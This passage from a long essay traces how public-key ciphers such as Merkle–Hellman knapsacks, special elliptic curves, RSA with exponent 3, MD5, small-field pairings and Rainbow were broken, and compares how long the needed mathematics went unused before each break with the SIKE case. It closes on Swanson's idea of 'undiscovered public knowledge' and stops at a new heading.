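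NP-completeness offered less protection than it seemed to. *Cryptanalysis of Knapsack Cryptography* (Peikert and Crockett, 2013) points out that it concerns the worst case, so most instances could still be easy. The public keys are not typical instances either, because each one conceals an easy list. *On the Security of the Merkle-Hellman Cryptographic Scheme* (Shamir and Zippel) broke a simplified version of the cipher, but found that the full version seemed to resist the same attack. *The Cryptographic Security of Compact Knapsacks* (Shamir) even argued that, under certain assumptions, finding the hidden list is as difficult as solving subset-sum problems in general. Shamir also kept one of the flyers Merkle had sent out offering $100 to anyone who could break the cipher.

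### From thin triangles to short vectors

The tool Shamir eventually used came from a question about triangles. Smeets recounts in *The History of the LLL-algorithm* that in May 1980 Peter van Emde Boas and Alberto Marchetti-Spaccamela were looking for a fast way to decide whether a triangle in the plane contains a point with whole-number coordinates. A big triangle always contains one, and for a small triangle you can check the nearby points. Neither approach works if the triangle is very long and thin, because there are too many nearby points to check.

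Van Emde Boas took the question to Hendrik Lenstra, a number theorist in Amsterdam, who saw at once that he could answer it with a method of Gauss's. Lenstra first stretched the plane until the triangle had a regular shape, which turned the square grid of whole-number points into a skewed lattice. Gauss's method then finds a good basis for that lattice, so that its points lie in well-separated parallel rows. If the triangle is large compared with the gap between the rows, it must contain a lattice point. Otherwise only a few rows cross it (at most three, Lenstra calculated in *Integer Programming and Cryptography*), and each row is easy to check.

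The triangle question is a small case of *integer programming*, the problem of finding whole numbers that satisfy a list of linear inequalities. Lenstra found that the same method works for any number of unknowns. In higher dimensions the rows become flat slices, and each slice gives a smaller problem of the same kind. The number of slices depends only on the number of unknowns, but it grows very quickly as unknowns are added. So the algorithm takes polynomial time when the number of unknowns is fixed, but is impractical when there are many. Lenstra circulated the first version in April 1981.

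The weakest part was the step that finds a good basis. This step, called *lattice reduction*, turns a basis of long, skewed vectors into a basis of short, nearly perpendicular vectors for the same lattice. Lenstra's algorithm for it became extremely slow as the dimension grew. László Lovász, who needed short lattice vectors for a separate problem in optimisation, sent Lenstra a much better algorithm in a letter dated 12 December 1981. Lenstra, his brother Arjen and Lovász published it in 1982, and mathematicians call it LLL after their initials.

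LLL takes the basis vectors v₁, …, vₙ in order and repeats two operations.

1. Size reduction: subtract whole-number multiples of the earlier vectors from each vector, to remove as much as possible of its overlap with them. Write vⱼ* for the part of vⱼ that is perpendicular to all the vectors before it. Afterwards, the component of each later vector along vⱼ* is at most half as long as vⱼ*.
2. Swap test: take two neighbours, vᵢ and vᵢ₊₁, and look only at the parts of them that are perpendicular to v₁, …, vᵢ₋₁. If the squared length of the second part is less than ¾ of the squared length of the first, swap the two vectors and go back to size reduction.

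The algorithm stops when no neighbouring vectors need swapping. For the basis (9, 4) and (7, 5), subtracting the first vector from the second gives (−2, 1). The squared lengths are 97 and 5, and 5 is less than ¾ of 97, so the algorithm swaps the two vectors. Adding three times (−2, 1) to (9, 4) gives (3, 7), whose squared length is 58. That is more than ¾ of 5, so the algorithm stops. The new basis, (−2, 1) and (3, 7), generates the same lattice, and its two vectors are almost perpendicular.

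Swapping vᵢ and vᵢ₊₁ changes only one of the lattices generated by an initial part of the basis, the one generated by the first i vectors. The factor ¾ ensures that each swap reduces the squared volume of that lattice's basic cell by at least a quarter. If all the entries are whole numbers, each of these squared volumes is a positive whole number, so the swaps must eventually stop. Lenstra's earlier, greedier algorithm moved any very short vector it found at the end of the basis straight to the front, which could make every lattice in between worse.

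The first vector LLL returns is guaranteed to be at most 2^((n−1)/2) times as long as the shortest nonzero vector in an n-dimensional lattice. That factor is 16 in nine dimensions and 2^50 in 101 dimensions, so the guarantee is weak for large lattices. In practice LLL does far better, and in low dimensions it usually finds the shortest vector. Lagarias and Odlyzko's *Solving Low-Density Subset Sum Problems* bounds the running time by a constant times n⁴ log B arithmetic operations, where B is the largest squared length in the starting basis. This is polynomial even when n varies.

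### Shamir's attack

Shamir had been trying to break the cipher for years and succeeded on 20 April 1982, as Kolata reported the following month. His attack starts from the way the receiver disguises her list. Write M for her secret modulus and U for the number that undoes her multiplier, which are 881 and 442 in the example. Multiplying a public weight aⱼ by U and subtracting M some number of times, kⱼ, gives back the private weight wⱼ:

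U·aⱼ − kⱼ·M = wⱼ.

Dividing by aⱼ·M gives

U/M − kⱼ/aⱼ = wⱼ/(aⱼ·M).

For the smallest private weights, the right-hand side is tiny, so the fractions kⱼ/aⱼ are very close to U/M and therefore to each other. In the example, the first three fractions are 148/295, 297/592 and 151/301, or about 0.50169, 0.50169 and 0.50166, and U/M is about 0.50170.

The attacker knows only the denominators of these fractions, but the fractions are so close together that few numerators are possible. Cross-multiplying the first two fractions gives 297 × 295 = 87,615 and 148 × 592 = 87,616, which differ by 1. The products for the first and third fractions differ by 3. For a realistic key with 100 weights, Odlyzko estimated that each product is around 2^400 and the difference is no more than about 2^100. Unrelated numbers almost never come that close, so a few inequalities of this kind usually determine the numerators.

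Finding the numerators is an integer programming problem with about five unknowns, however long the key is, so Lenstra's algorithm solves it in polynomial time. The receiver shuffled the public weights, so the attacker doesn't know which ones come from the smallest private weights. But there are only about n⁵ ways to choose five of the n weights, and the attacker can try them all.

The attacker doesn't need to find the real U and M, because any fraction close enough to U/M works as a key. In the example, 148/295 is close enough. Multiplying the public weights by 148 and keeping the remainders after division by 295 gives (0, 1, 3, 7, 14, 29, 60, 118), which is again superincreasing. The ciphertext 1129 becomes 122 = 118 + 3 + 1, so the second, third and eighth bits of the message are 1. The first weight has become 0, so this calculation doesn't determine the first bit. But the second, third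 and eighth public weights already add up to 1129, so the first bit must be 0. Choosing a fraction slightly above 148/295 avoids the zero weight. With numbers this small, a few wrong numerators also pass the closeness test, and an attacker would have to try each one.

Shamir's analysis relied on an unproved assumption about how these inequalities behave. Lagarias removed the assumption in *Performance Analysis of Shamir's Attack on the Basic Merkle-Hellman Knapsack Cryptosystem*. He proved that, for a fixed ratio of ciphertext length to message length, the share of keys that the attack fails to break shrinks at least as fast as 1/n.

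The press greatly overstated the result. In August 1982 *Scientific American* reported that Shamir had used Lenstra's algorithm to solve the general knapsack problem quickly. Lenstra wrote his article to correct this. A general knapsack problem with n weights has n unknowns, which makes his algorithm slower than trying all 2^n subsets. Shamir had solved only knapsacks made by disguising a superincreasing list, and only for the simplest of the several disguises Merkle and Hellman had proposed.

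### Reading the message as a short vector

In 1983 Lagarias and Odlyzko presented an attack that uses nothing about how the receiver made her key. Chor and Rivest (1985), in *A Knapsack Type Public Key Cryptosystem*, thought it seemed the strongest of the attacks for that reason. It turns the ciphertext directly into a lattice problem. For weights a₁, …, aₙ and total s, the lattice has n + 1 basis vectors:

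- (1, 0, …, 0, −a₁)
- (0, 1, …, 0, −a₂), and so on down to
- (0, 0, …, 1, −aₙ)
- (0, 0, …, 0, s)

Now add the last vector to the ones for the weights that the sender used. The final entry of the result is s minus the sum of those weights, which is zero, and the other entries are the bits of the message. In the example, this gives (0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0), which has length √3, while the basis vectors have lengths from about 14 to 1129. No nonzero vector in this lattice is shorter than √3, and the only other vector of that length is the same one with its signs reversed. So anyone who can find a shortest nonzero vector can read the message.

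Whether this works for a longer key depends on the key's *density*, n/log₂(max a), where max a is the largest weight. Density is roughly the number of message bits per bit of ciphertext. In the example it is 8/log₂ 592 ≈ 0.87.

Large weights, and so a low density, help the attacker because they make it unlikely that some other short combination of weights cancels out. Lagarias and Odlyzko made this precise. The attacker can assume that at most half of the message bits are 1, since otherwise he can swap the roles of 0 and 1 and subtract s from the sum of all the weights. The message vector then has length at most √(n/2). At most 2^(1.54725n) whole-number vectors with n entries are that short. If the weights are random numbers up to B, each of those vectors is in the lattice with a probability of roughly 1/B. So when B is well above 2^(1.54725n), the message vector is probably the shortest.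 This corresponds to a density below 1/1.54725, or about 0.6463.

Two groups later raised the threshold to about 0.9408. LaMacchia (1993), a member of one group, wrote that Joux and Stern had found essentially the same result at about the same time, and that they all published it in a joint paper. They raised the threshold by shifting the lattice so that the solution's entries are ½ and −½ instead of 1 and 0. The solution vector then has length √n/2, and fewer other lattice vectors are that short. The example's density of 0.87 lies between the old and new thresholds, but both describe what happens as n grows and guarantee nothing for eight weights. A Merkle–Hellman key of the recommended size has 100 weights of about 200 bits, so its density of about 0.5 is below both thresholds.

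The thresholds assume that the attacker can find the shortest vector, but LLL guarantees only a fairly short one. With that guarantee alone, the proof covers densities up to about 2/n, as Peikert and Crockett show using Alan Frieze's simplified version. For 100 weights, each would have to be about 5,000 bits long, far longer than anyone would use. In Lagarias and Odlyzko's experiments, the attack worked at much higher densities than they could prove. Odlyzko concluded that anyone judging a knapsack cipher should assume that attackers can find shortest vectors.

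### The other knapsack ciphers fall

Merkle and Hellman had also proposed a stronger version, in which the receiver disguises her list several times, with a new modulus and multiplier each time. After Shamir's announcement, Hellman advised users of the basic cipher to use this version. Ronald Graham and Shamir had their own variant, which added noise to the private list before disguising it. Shamir told Kolata that "from now on it will be an infinite game", in which people would attack each new variant and replace it with a newer one.

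The best-known variants lasted about two more years. By 1983 Leonard Adleman had broken the Graham–Shamir version. He also proposed an attack on the repeatedly disguised, or *iterated*, cipher, but it relied on an assumption that seemed to fail when Brickell, Lagarias and Odlyzko tried it on numerical examples.

Lagarias, in *Knapsack Public Key Cryptosystems and Diophantine Approximation* (1983), explained why repeating the disguise helps so little. The ratios a₂/a₁, a₃/a₁ and so on of the public weights can be approximated by fractions that all share one smaller denominator. The best such fractions are far closer for a disguised superincreasing list than for a random one, and Shamir's attack works by finding them. Lagarias proved that an unusually close set of fractions still exists after any fixed number of disguises. Turning that set into a usable key then requires solving a harder, nonlinear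 problem, which he could do for two disguises but not in general.

Ernest Brickell broke the iterated cipher in 1984, a year after publishing a low-density attack of his own. In *Cryptanalytic Attacks on the Multiplicative Knapsack Cryptosystem* (July 1984), Odlyzko broke Shamir's fast signature scheme and some simple variants of another Merkle–Hellman cipher, which multiplies weights instead of adding them. Similar attacks worked on an authentication scheme by Schöbi and Massey.

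Benny Chor and Ronald Rivest presented a new knapsack cipher at the same 1984 conference as Brickell's attack. It used arithmetic in finite fields and had no superincreasing list to uncover. It remained unbroken until 1998, when Serge Vaudenay broke it for the parameters its designers had suggested. By then cryptographers had also used lattice reduction to attack some careless uses of RSA, and a few had begun to build ciphers and signatures on lattice problems that LLL cannot solve well enough.

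### How old the mathematics was

Lagrange and Gauss worked out reduction in two dimensions in the late eighteenth century, in the language of quadratic forms. Hermite extended it to any number of dimensions around 1850, and Minkowski proved strong bounds on the length of the shortest vector in the 1890s. Mathematicians had therefore long known that good bases exist, but they had no way to compute one in polynomial time when the dimension is large. The low-density attack needs such a method because its lattice has one more dimension than the key has weights. LLL provided one four years after the cipher appeared, so it counts as new theory.

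For Shamir's attack, the answer depends on which methods it needs. Lenstra wrote in 1984 that he had not heard of anyone running his integer programming algorithm, and suspected that older methods were adequate for small numbers of unknowns. Soon after hearing of the attack, Odlyzko realised that continued fractions, a classical method for approximating a number by simple fractions, could replace Lenstra's algorithm and would be much faster. Odlyzko confirmed in his survey that they break the basic cipher at its recommended size, but they fail if the private weights are somewhat larger. Shamir told Kolata he had known that Lenstra's algorithm might be unnecessary, and had used it to show that simple changes to the cipher would not help.

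| Attack | Newest ingredient | Target public | Break | Ingredient age | Exposure time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shamir's, with Lenstra's algorithm | 1981 | 1978 | 1982 | 1 year | 1 year |
| Shamir's, with continued fractions | 18th century | 1978 | 1982 | about 200 years | 4 years |
| Low-density attack | 1982 | 1978 | 1983 | 1 year | 1 year |
| SIKE | 1997 | 2011 | 2022 | 25 years | 11 years |

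Whichever ingredient one counts for Shamir's attack, the exposure time was much shorter than SIKE's. (Lagarias's analysis of the attack dates Shamir's discovery to 1981, which would shorten it further, but Kolata's article appeared within six weeks of the event and is probably right.)

The continued-fraction version was a latent insight, since someone who searched the mathematical literature thoroughly in 1979 with this cipher in mind might have found it. The low-density attack could not have been found that way, because LLL did not yet exist.

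The knapsack ciphers also had many more people working on them than SIKE did. Hellman told Kolata that he and his colleagues had looked at approaches similar to Shamir's but couldn't get them to work, and that Shamir knew more about integer programming. According to Odlyzko, two other groups (Eier and Lagger; Desmedt, Vandewalle and Govaerts) had already made many of the crucial observations about the cipher's weaknesses. Shamir's main contribution was to notice that Lenstra's theorem would complete the attack. With so many people close to an attack, it is not surprising that one of them used the new theorem within a year.

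LLL led to another result even sooner. Arjen Lenstra already had a method for factoring polynomials that used lattice reduction, but nobody thought it mattered much, because the reduction was too slow. According to Smeets, when Lovász's letter arrived, Hendrik Lenstra realised that the new algorithm made the whole method run in polynomial time, which experts had thought impossible, and he spent several days looking for a mistake. The result was correct, and the 1982 paper that introduced LLL took its title from it.

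The link between Gauss's method and integer programming is the best candidate in this story for something that lay unused for a long time. When van Emde Boas and Marchetti-Spaccamela visited Lenstra in October 1980, Lenstra was about to send them away because he had already answered their question about triangles. But he asked why the question was interesting, and they told him it was a special case of integer programming. Van Emde Boas left to teach a class, and when he returned 45 minutes later, Lenstra had the general method. Lenstra was not working on integer programming at the time, and later said he would probably never have found the algorithm if nobody had asked him about the triangle.

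## Other breaks and the age of the mathematics behind them

The theorem behind the attack on SIKE was 25 years old, and for eleven years nobody connected it to the cipher. The knapsack ciphers were broken within one to four years of an attack becoming possible. Seven other well-known breaks help show which delay is more typical. Four of them, three against elliptic-curve ciphers and one against RSA, clearly use an old result. The other three, against the hash function MD5, a family of pairing-based ciphers and the signature scheme Rainbow, seem at first to come from new ideas.

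### The Weil pairing and supersingular curves

Neal Koblitz and Victor Miller independently proposed elliptic-curve ciphers in 1985. To break one, an attacker has to find a *discrete logarithm*, which means finding the number s from a point P and the point sP. Older ciphers use the same problem in a finite field (a finite number system that allows division), where the attacker has to find s from g and g^s.

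The finite-field version is easier because of a method called *index calculus*. The attacker raises g to random powers and keeps the results that factor completely into small primes. Each result gives an equation relating the logarithms of those primes, and with enough equations the attacker can solve for the logarithms. One more lucky factorization then gives s. *Elliptic Curve Cryptography* (Koblitz, Koblitz and Menezes, 2008) traces the method to Maurice Kraitchik's work in the 1920s. Miller argued in 1985 that the points of an elliptic curve have no useful counterpart to small primes, which is why elliptic-curve keys can be so short.

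For some curves, though, an attacker can move the problem into a finite field. The Weil pairing, which André Weil introduced in 1940 for use in number theory, turns two torsion points P and Q into a root of unity e(P, Q), and e(sP, Q) = e(P, Q)^s. The attacker therefore computes both pairings and uses index calculus to look for s. If the curve's field has q elements, the pairing's values lie in a field with q^k elements, where k depends on the curve. For most curves k is so large that the attack is useless, but for supersingular curves k is at most 6. With a 256-bit curve and k = 2, the problem moves into a 512-bit field, which is far too small to be safe.

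Alfred Menezes, Tatsuaki Okamoto and Scott Vanstone published this attack in 1991. A random curve over a field with p elements has only about a 1/√p chance of being supersingular, but early authors often used supersingular curves as examples because their points are easy to count. Koblitz and colleagues write that those authors later regretted this choice.

For most of the 51 years between Weil's paper and the attack, nobody could compute the pairing for numbers of cryptographic size. Miller (2024) recounts in *Short Programs for Functions on Curves* how he found a way to do it. The computer scientist Manuel Blum had challenged him to relate the two discrete logarithm problems, and Miller realised that the Weil pairing might connect them. But the pairing is a ratio of two polynomials whose degrees grow exponentially with the length of the key. After a talk by Erich Kaltofen, Miller saw how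 to evaluate it in a short sequence of steps without writing the polynomials out.

Miller finished his manuscript in May 1986. STOC, a leading theory conference, rejected it, and he didn't try to publish it elsewhere because he thought very few people would care. He gave copies to people who might be interested, including Vanstone, who used the algorithm in the 1991 attack. So Miller had both the algorithm and the idea of connecting the two problems five years before the break. That part of the delay seems to have been due more to slow circulation than to nobody having thought of the connection.

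### Curves with exactly p points

An elliptic curve over a field with p elements, where p is prime, is *anomalous* if it has exactly p points. Atsuko Miyaji proposed such curves for practical use in 1992. General-purpose attacks take about √p steps on them, and the Weil pairing attack can't work at all, because it would need p to divide p^k − 1. But Smart (1999), in *The Discrete Logarithm Problem on Elliptic Curves of Trace One*, showed that an attacker can break them in a number of steps proportional to the number of digits in p. For a 256-bit p, that is at most about a thousand curve additions, compared with 2^128 steps for the general-purpose attacks.

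The attack works by finding a function L, with values modulo p, that satisfies L(sP) = s·L(P). Then s is just L(sP) divided by L(P). Takakazu Satoh and Kiyomichi Araki started from an old function that almost has this property for ordinary numbers, as they explain in *Fermat Quotient と Anomalous 楕円曲線の離散対数の多項式時間解法アルゴリズムについて* (1998). The *Fermat quotient* of a number a is

L(a) = (a^(p−1) − 1)/p, reduced modulo p.

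In 1828 Niels Henrik Abel asked, in effect, whether L(a) can be zero for a between 1 and p, and in 1850 Gotthold Eisenstein found that L(ab) = L(a) + L(b). For p = 5, for example, L(2) = 3, L(3) = 1 and L(6) = 4. But 6 and 1 are the same number modulo 5, and L(1) = 0, so L isn't well defined modulo p and can't break the older ciphers. A deeper problem is that the powers of g repeat after p − 1 steps, while the values of L repeat after p. On an anomalous curve the multiples of P also repeat after p steps, so Satoh and Araki could build a version of L that works.

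Smart describes the construction in terms of *lifting*, in which the attacker replaces the coordinates of P and Q = sP modulo p with coordinates modulo p² that still satisfy the curve's equation. Adding p copies of a lifted point gives a point that is zero modulo p but usually not modulo p². For points this close to zero, the curve has a *p-adic logarithm*, which turns addition of points into addition of numbers. Modulo p², the logarithm of a point (x, y) is −x/y. The lift of Q need not be exactly s times the lift of P, but multiplying their difference by p gives zero modulo p².

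Smart's worked example uses the curve y² = x³ + 39x² + x + 41 over the field with 43 elements, with P = (0, 16) and Q = (10, 36). The attacker lifts the 16 to 16 + 20 × 43 = 876, because 876² leaves remainder 41 when divided by 43², and lifts the 36 to 36 + 40 × 43 = 1,756 in the same way. After multiplication by 43, the two lifted points have logarithms 19 × 43 and 3 × 43. So 19s must leave remainder 3 when divided by 43, which gives s = 16. About one lift in p fails, and the attacker then picks another.

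None of the underlying mathematics was new. Élisabeth Lutz had studied elliptic curves over the p-adic numbers in 1937, and Smart cited a 1986 textbook for the logarithm. Semaev's *Evaluation of discrete logarithms in a group of p-torsion points* (1998) gave an equally fast attack using a different method, which drew on a 1958 paper by Jean-Pierre Serre. In Serre's paper, each point of order p corresponds to a differential on the curve, and adding points corresponds to adding their differentials.

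Semaev submitted his paper in August 1995. Satoh and Araki heard about Smart's work only after finishing their own, and about Semaev's at a workshop in Waterloo in November 1997. Three groups found an attack independently within about two years. This is much better evidence that an idea was ready to be found than the two overlapping discoveries in the SIKE case.

Lifting has not worked against ordinary curves. In September 1998 Joseph Silverman circulated a plan called xedni calculus ("index" backwards). It lifts a few combinations of P and Q to points with whole-number coordinates, then looks for a curve through them on which the lifted points are related. According to Koblitz and colleagues, the method was extremely inefficient, for basically the reason Miller had given in 1985.

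### Weil descent

Smart's *How Secure are Elliptic Curves over Composite Extension Fields?* (2001) explains that some designers chose fields with q^n elements, where q is a power of 2 and n is 4 or 5, because lookup tables for a small subfield make the arithmetic faster. An element of such a field can be written as a list of n elements of the field with q elements, much as a complex number can be written as a pair of real numbers. Rewriting the curve's equation this way gives n equations over the small field, and their solutions form an n-dimensional object. Weil also introduced this construction, in the 1950s.

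Gerhard Frey suggested using it against ciphers in a September 1998 workshop talk, "How to disguise an elliptic curve", listed in CACR's *ECC '98 (slides from talks)* (1998). The attacker looks for a new curve inside the n-dimensional object and moves the discrete logarithm problem to that curve's Jacobian. The new curve is more complicated, but its field is much smaller.

Cryptographers had already learned that more complicated curves can be easier to attack. In 1989 Koblitz proposed ciphers based on Jacobians of high-genus curves, thinking the problem would be at least as hard there as on an elliptic curve. Adleman, DeMarrais and Huang showed in 1994 that it is much easier. An element of such a Jacobian is a pair of polynomials, and polynomials of low degree can serve as the small primes in index calculus. Koblitz and his co-authors later called his assumption a "rookie mistake" because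 he had confused conceptual complexity with computational complexity. Even so, David Jao, one of SIDH's designers, found it surprising in 2022 that someone had attacked elliptic curves by way of higher-dimensional objects.

Gaudry, Hess and Smart (2002), in *Constructive and Destructive Facets of Weil Descent on Elliptic Curves*, turned Frey's suggestion into a working method. They used it first to construct new ciphers and then to attack the original ones. For fixed n their attack takes roughly q² steps, compared with q^(n/2) for general-purpose attacks, but the constant factor grows so quickly with n that the gain may come only for fields larger than anyone uses. For n = 4, they found that about one curve in q is weaker at practical sizes. Weil descent doesn't apply to fields with a prime number of elements, so this was only a partial break.

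The new curves have fairly small genus (at most 8 when n = 4), so the attack also needed a version of index calculus that works well for small genus. Pierrick Gaudry published one in 2000, the same year he and his co-authors submitted the attack.

Frey had also worked with Kani on the gluing construction behind the SIKE attack, so at least one mathematician knew the construction and was interested in attacking elliptic-curve ciphers well before SIDH existed.

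### RSA with exponent 3

An RSA user publishes a modulus N and an exponent e, and the sender encrypts a message m as the remainder when m^e is divided by N. Small exponents such as 3 make encryption fast. An attacker may already know most of the message, perhaps because it always begins with the same text. Then m = b + x, where b is the known part and x, the unknown part, is fairly small. With e = 3 and ciphertext c, the polynomial p(x) = (b + x)³ − c is divisible by N at the correct x.

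Finding such an x is hard in general, but solving an equation over the whole numbers is easy. So the attacker looks for a different polynomial that is also divisible by N at the right x, with coefficients so small that its value there is less than N. The only multiple of N that small is zero, so x is a root of this polynomial over the whole numbers. The polynomials p(x), N, Nx and Nx² are all divisible by N at the right x, and so is any whole-number combination of them. These combinations form a lattice, so lattice reduction can find one with small coefficients. This works if x is smaller than about N^(1/6).

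In 1996, Don Coppersmith presented an improvement that includes products of powers of p and powers of N. At the right x, these products are divisible by a higher power of N, so the coefficients can be larger. This raises the limit to about N^(1/3), which lets an attacker recover about 341 unknown bits instead of 170 for a 1,024-bit N. According to *Small Solutions to Polynomial Equations, and Low Exponent RSA Vulnerabilities* (Coppersmith, 1997), RSA with exponent 3 is therefore vulnerable if the attacker knows two thirds of a message, or if two messages agree over eight ninths of their length. RSA with enough random padding resists these attacks.

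In 1985, three years after LLL appeared, Johan Håstad applied lattice reduction to RSA with small exponents to recover a message sent to several people. Nguyen and Stern (2001), in *The Two Faces of Lattices in Cryptology*, describe his result as a weaker version of one of Coppersmith's theorems. It took another eleven years to find Coppersmith's better method.

### MD5, pairings over small fields, and Rainbow

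A *hash function* turns a message of any length into a short fingerprint, and it fails if someone can find a *collision*, two messages with the same fingerprint. MD5, which Ronald Rivest published in 1992, has 128-bit fingerprints, so a generic search for a collision takes about 2^64 computations. In August 2004 Xiaoyun Wang and three colleagues announced collisions that took about an hour to find on a large IBM server. They picked a small difference between two messages and followed it through the steps of the function until it canceled out. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir had published this approach, differential cryptanalysis, in 1990. Bert den Boer and Antoon Bosselaers used it against part of MD5 in 1993, but they didn't get a collision for the whole function. Wang's group added two new techniques. They tracked differences in arithmetic and in individual bits at the same time, and they adjusted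 the messages so that most of the conditions in the early steps held automatically instead of by luck.

The 2013 discrete logarithm algorithms weakened ciphers that the Weil pairing had made possible. From 2001, Dan Boneh, Matt Franklin and others used the pairing to build new kinds of cipher, some of them on the supersingular curves that designers had avoided since 1991. Some convenient versions relied on discrete logarithms being hard in fields with 2^n or 3^n elements. Coppersmith's 1984 algorithm for fields with 2^n elements had a running time of roughly exp(n^(1/3)), and nobody improved the exponent of 1/3 for almost thirty years. In 2013 Antoine Joux reduced it to about 1/4, and within months he and three co-authors had an algorithm whose running time grows only slightly faster than a polynomial. Göloğlu, Granger, McGuire and Zumbrägel found closely related methods at about the same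 time. In 2014 Granger, Kleinjung and Zumbrägel estimated that one curve thought to have 128-bit security had about 59 bits, and they broke another outright.

These algorithms use an identity from the nineteenth century. In a field with q elements, x^q − x is the product of (x − a) over every element a. For example, with q = 3, x³ − x = x(x − 1)(x − 2) modulo 3. Index calculus needs expressions that split into small pieces. Attackers normally find these by trial and error, but x^q − x always splits completely. Replacing x with fractions such as (ax + b)/(cx + d) gives many more equations of this kind. They help only if the other side is simple too. The 2013 groups achieved that by describing the field in a new way, a step that a specialist who knew the identity would still have had to invent.

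Rainbow is the hardest of the seven to classify. Jintai Ding and Dieter Schmidt proposed it in 2005, and it was a finalist in NIST's competition when Ward Beullens published *Breaking Rainbow Takes a Weekend on a Laptop* in February 2022. For the smallest parameters in the second-round submission, the attack recovers the secret key in 53 hours on average. With these parameters, the public key consists of 64 quadratic polynomials in 96 variables over a field with 16 elements. If P(y) is the list of their values at y, the secret key includes a 32-dimensional space of inputs y for which P(y) = 0.

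The attacker fixes a random x and considers P(x + y) − P(x) − P(y), which is linear in y. This linear map sends the secret space into another space of dimension 32. A random linear map between two such spaces sends some nonzero vector to zero with probability about 1/16, and so does this one. So for about one x in 16, some nonzero vector y in the secret space satisfies 64 linear equations that the attacker can write down. These equations cut the number of unknowns from 96 to 32, and a computer can then solve the 64 quadratic equations. The rest of the key follows easily from that vector.

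This attack uses only linear algebra and methods for solving quadratic systems that had been public since 2000. In a 2020 paper, Beullens described Rainbow in terms of these hidden spaces, which makes the attack much easier to see, and he found it afterward. The exposure time is two years if that description counts as an ingredient, or 17 years, longer than for SIKE, if it is only a helpful way of looking at the scheme.

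### The cases side by side

As before, T is the year the target became public, I is the year of the last needed ingredient, and B is the year of the break. Ages and times are in years. The last column gives the exposure time under another reasonable choice of dates.

| Break | T | Last needed ingredient (I) | B | Ingredient age | Exposure time | Exposure time, dated differently |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
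| Knapsack, Shamir | 1978 | Lenstra's algorithm (1981) | 1982 | 1 | 1 | 4 (continued fractions) |
| Knapsack, low density | 1978 | LLL (1982) | 1983 | 1 | 1 | – |
| Supersingular curves | 1985 | Miller's algorithm (1986) | 1991 | 5 | 5 | 6 (Weil pairing, 1940) |
| Anomalous curves, Semaev | 1992 | Serre's result (1958) | 1995 | 37 | 3 | 10 (T = 1985) |
| Anomalous curves, Smart; Satoh and Araki | 1992 | p-adic logarithm (1937) | 1997 | 60 | 5 | 12 (T = 1985) |
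| RSA with exponent 3 | 1977 | Coppersmith's extra polynomials (1996) | 1996 | 0 | 0 | 14 (LLL, 1982) |
| Weil descent | 1985 | Gaudry's algorithm (2000) | 2000 | 0 | 0 | 6 (high-genus index calculus, 1994) |
| MD5 | 1992 | Wang's techniques (2004) | 2004 | 0 | 0 | 12 (differential cryptanalysis, 1990) |
| Pairings over small fields | 2001 | New field description (2013) | 2013 | 0 | 0 | 12 (identity for x^q − x) |
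| Rainbow | 2005 | Hidden-space description (2020) | 2022 | 2 | 2 | 17 (quadratic solvers, 2000) |
| SIKE | 2011 | Kani's theorem (1997) | 2022 | 25 | 11 | 11 (gluing formulas, 2000) |

For the attack on supersingular curves, the ingredient age depends heavily on which ingredients we count. It is 51 years if we count only the Weil pairing (I = 1940), but five years if we also count Miller's algorithm (I = 1986). The later date is better because the attack needs a fast way to compute the pairing. The choice hardly changes the exposure time (six years or five), since elliptic-curve ciphers date only from 1985.

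Even then, it isn't obvious when Miller's algorithm became available. A journal first published an extended version in 2004, and using that date would give an exposure time of minus 13 years. But Hendrik Lenstra mentioned the algorithm in a talk in 1986, and Burt Kaliski used it in his 1988 doctoral thesis. For a result that circulates privately, the sensible date is probably when specialists outside the author's circle could first have learned of it.

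SIKE's exposure time is more than twice the next longest using the datings in the main columns, but unremarkable using the alternatives in the last column. Several of those alternatives are misleading because they count years of active work on an idea as years when it lay unused. For RSA and MD5, researchers applied the tool to the target early on and then spent years improving the attack, and specialists had been refining index calculus for small fields since the 1980s. That leaves the anomalous curves, and perhaps Rainbow, as the cases most like SIKE. The list also contains only successes, so it leaves out old results that led nowhere when people tried them on ciphers, as xedni calculus did.

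Most of the large ingredient ages arise because the mathematics existed long before the system it helped break. Lutz's work was 55 years old when Miyaji proposed anomalous curves, and Serre's was 34. The Weil pairing predates elliptic-curve ciphers by 45 years, and Kani's theorem predates SIDH by 14. The low-density knapsack attack, Weil descent and the attacks on RSA, MD5 and small-field pairings needed tools that did not yet exist, and attackers used each tool within about a year of its appearance. The attacks on anomalous curves and SIKE, the continued-fraction attack on the knapsack cipher and possibly the attack on Rainbow were the only ones delayed mainly because no one had connected the mathematics to the system. Those delays lasted between three and 17 years.

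## Finding answers that are already in print

Castryck and Decru found Kani's theorem by searching the literature, but only after a failed project had given them a reason to look. In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, proposed looking directly for missed connections, which he called *undiscovered public knowledge*. In his model, two groups of researchers don't read or cite each other. One has shown that A affects B, and the other that B affects C. Someone who read both literatures could suggest that A affects C.

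Swanson's example was Raynaud's syndrome, in which blood vessels in the fingers and toes constrict too strongly in the cold. Researchers had linked it to thick blood, platelets that clump easily, and overreactive blood vessels. Others had found that fish oil thins the blood, makes platelets clump less, and relaxes the vessels. Swanson collected 25 articles on fish oil and 34 on Raynaud's. Together they implied that fish oil might help Raynaud's patients, but none of the articles stated this, and nothing in their reference lists suggested a connection.

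Three doctors at Albany Medical College, Ralph DiGiacomo, Joel Kremer and Dhiraj Shah, tested the treatment in *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989). They randomly assigned 32 patients to take 12 capsules a day of either fish oil or olive oil, without telling them which. In the fish-oil group, the median time in the cold before an attack rose by about half. The benefit appeared only in patients whose Raynaud's was not caused by another disease. Swanson cited the trial to support his broader claim that unconnected literatures are a source of new knowledge. But the trial was small, and fish oil has not become a standard treatment.

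Swanson's method is to combine findings from separate articles, since no single article contained the answer. In one respect this works better in mathematics than in medicine, because if one theorem shows that A implies B and another that B implies C, then A certainly implies C. In medicine each link is a tendency that holds in some patients, so the chain gives only a hypothesis, which still needs a trial.

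The method's main difficulty is the number of candidates. Ten thousand research topics form about 50 million pairs, and many of them share some intermediate term, such as "blood pressure". A computer can easily list them all, but people can check only a tiny fraction.

### Sleeping beauties

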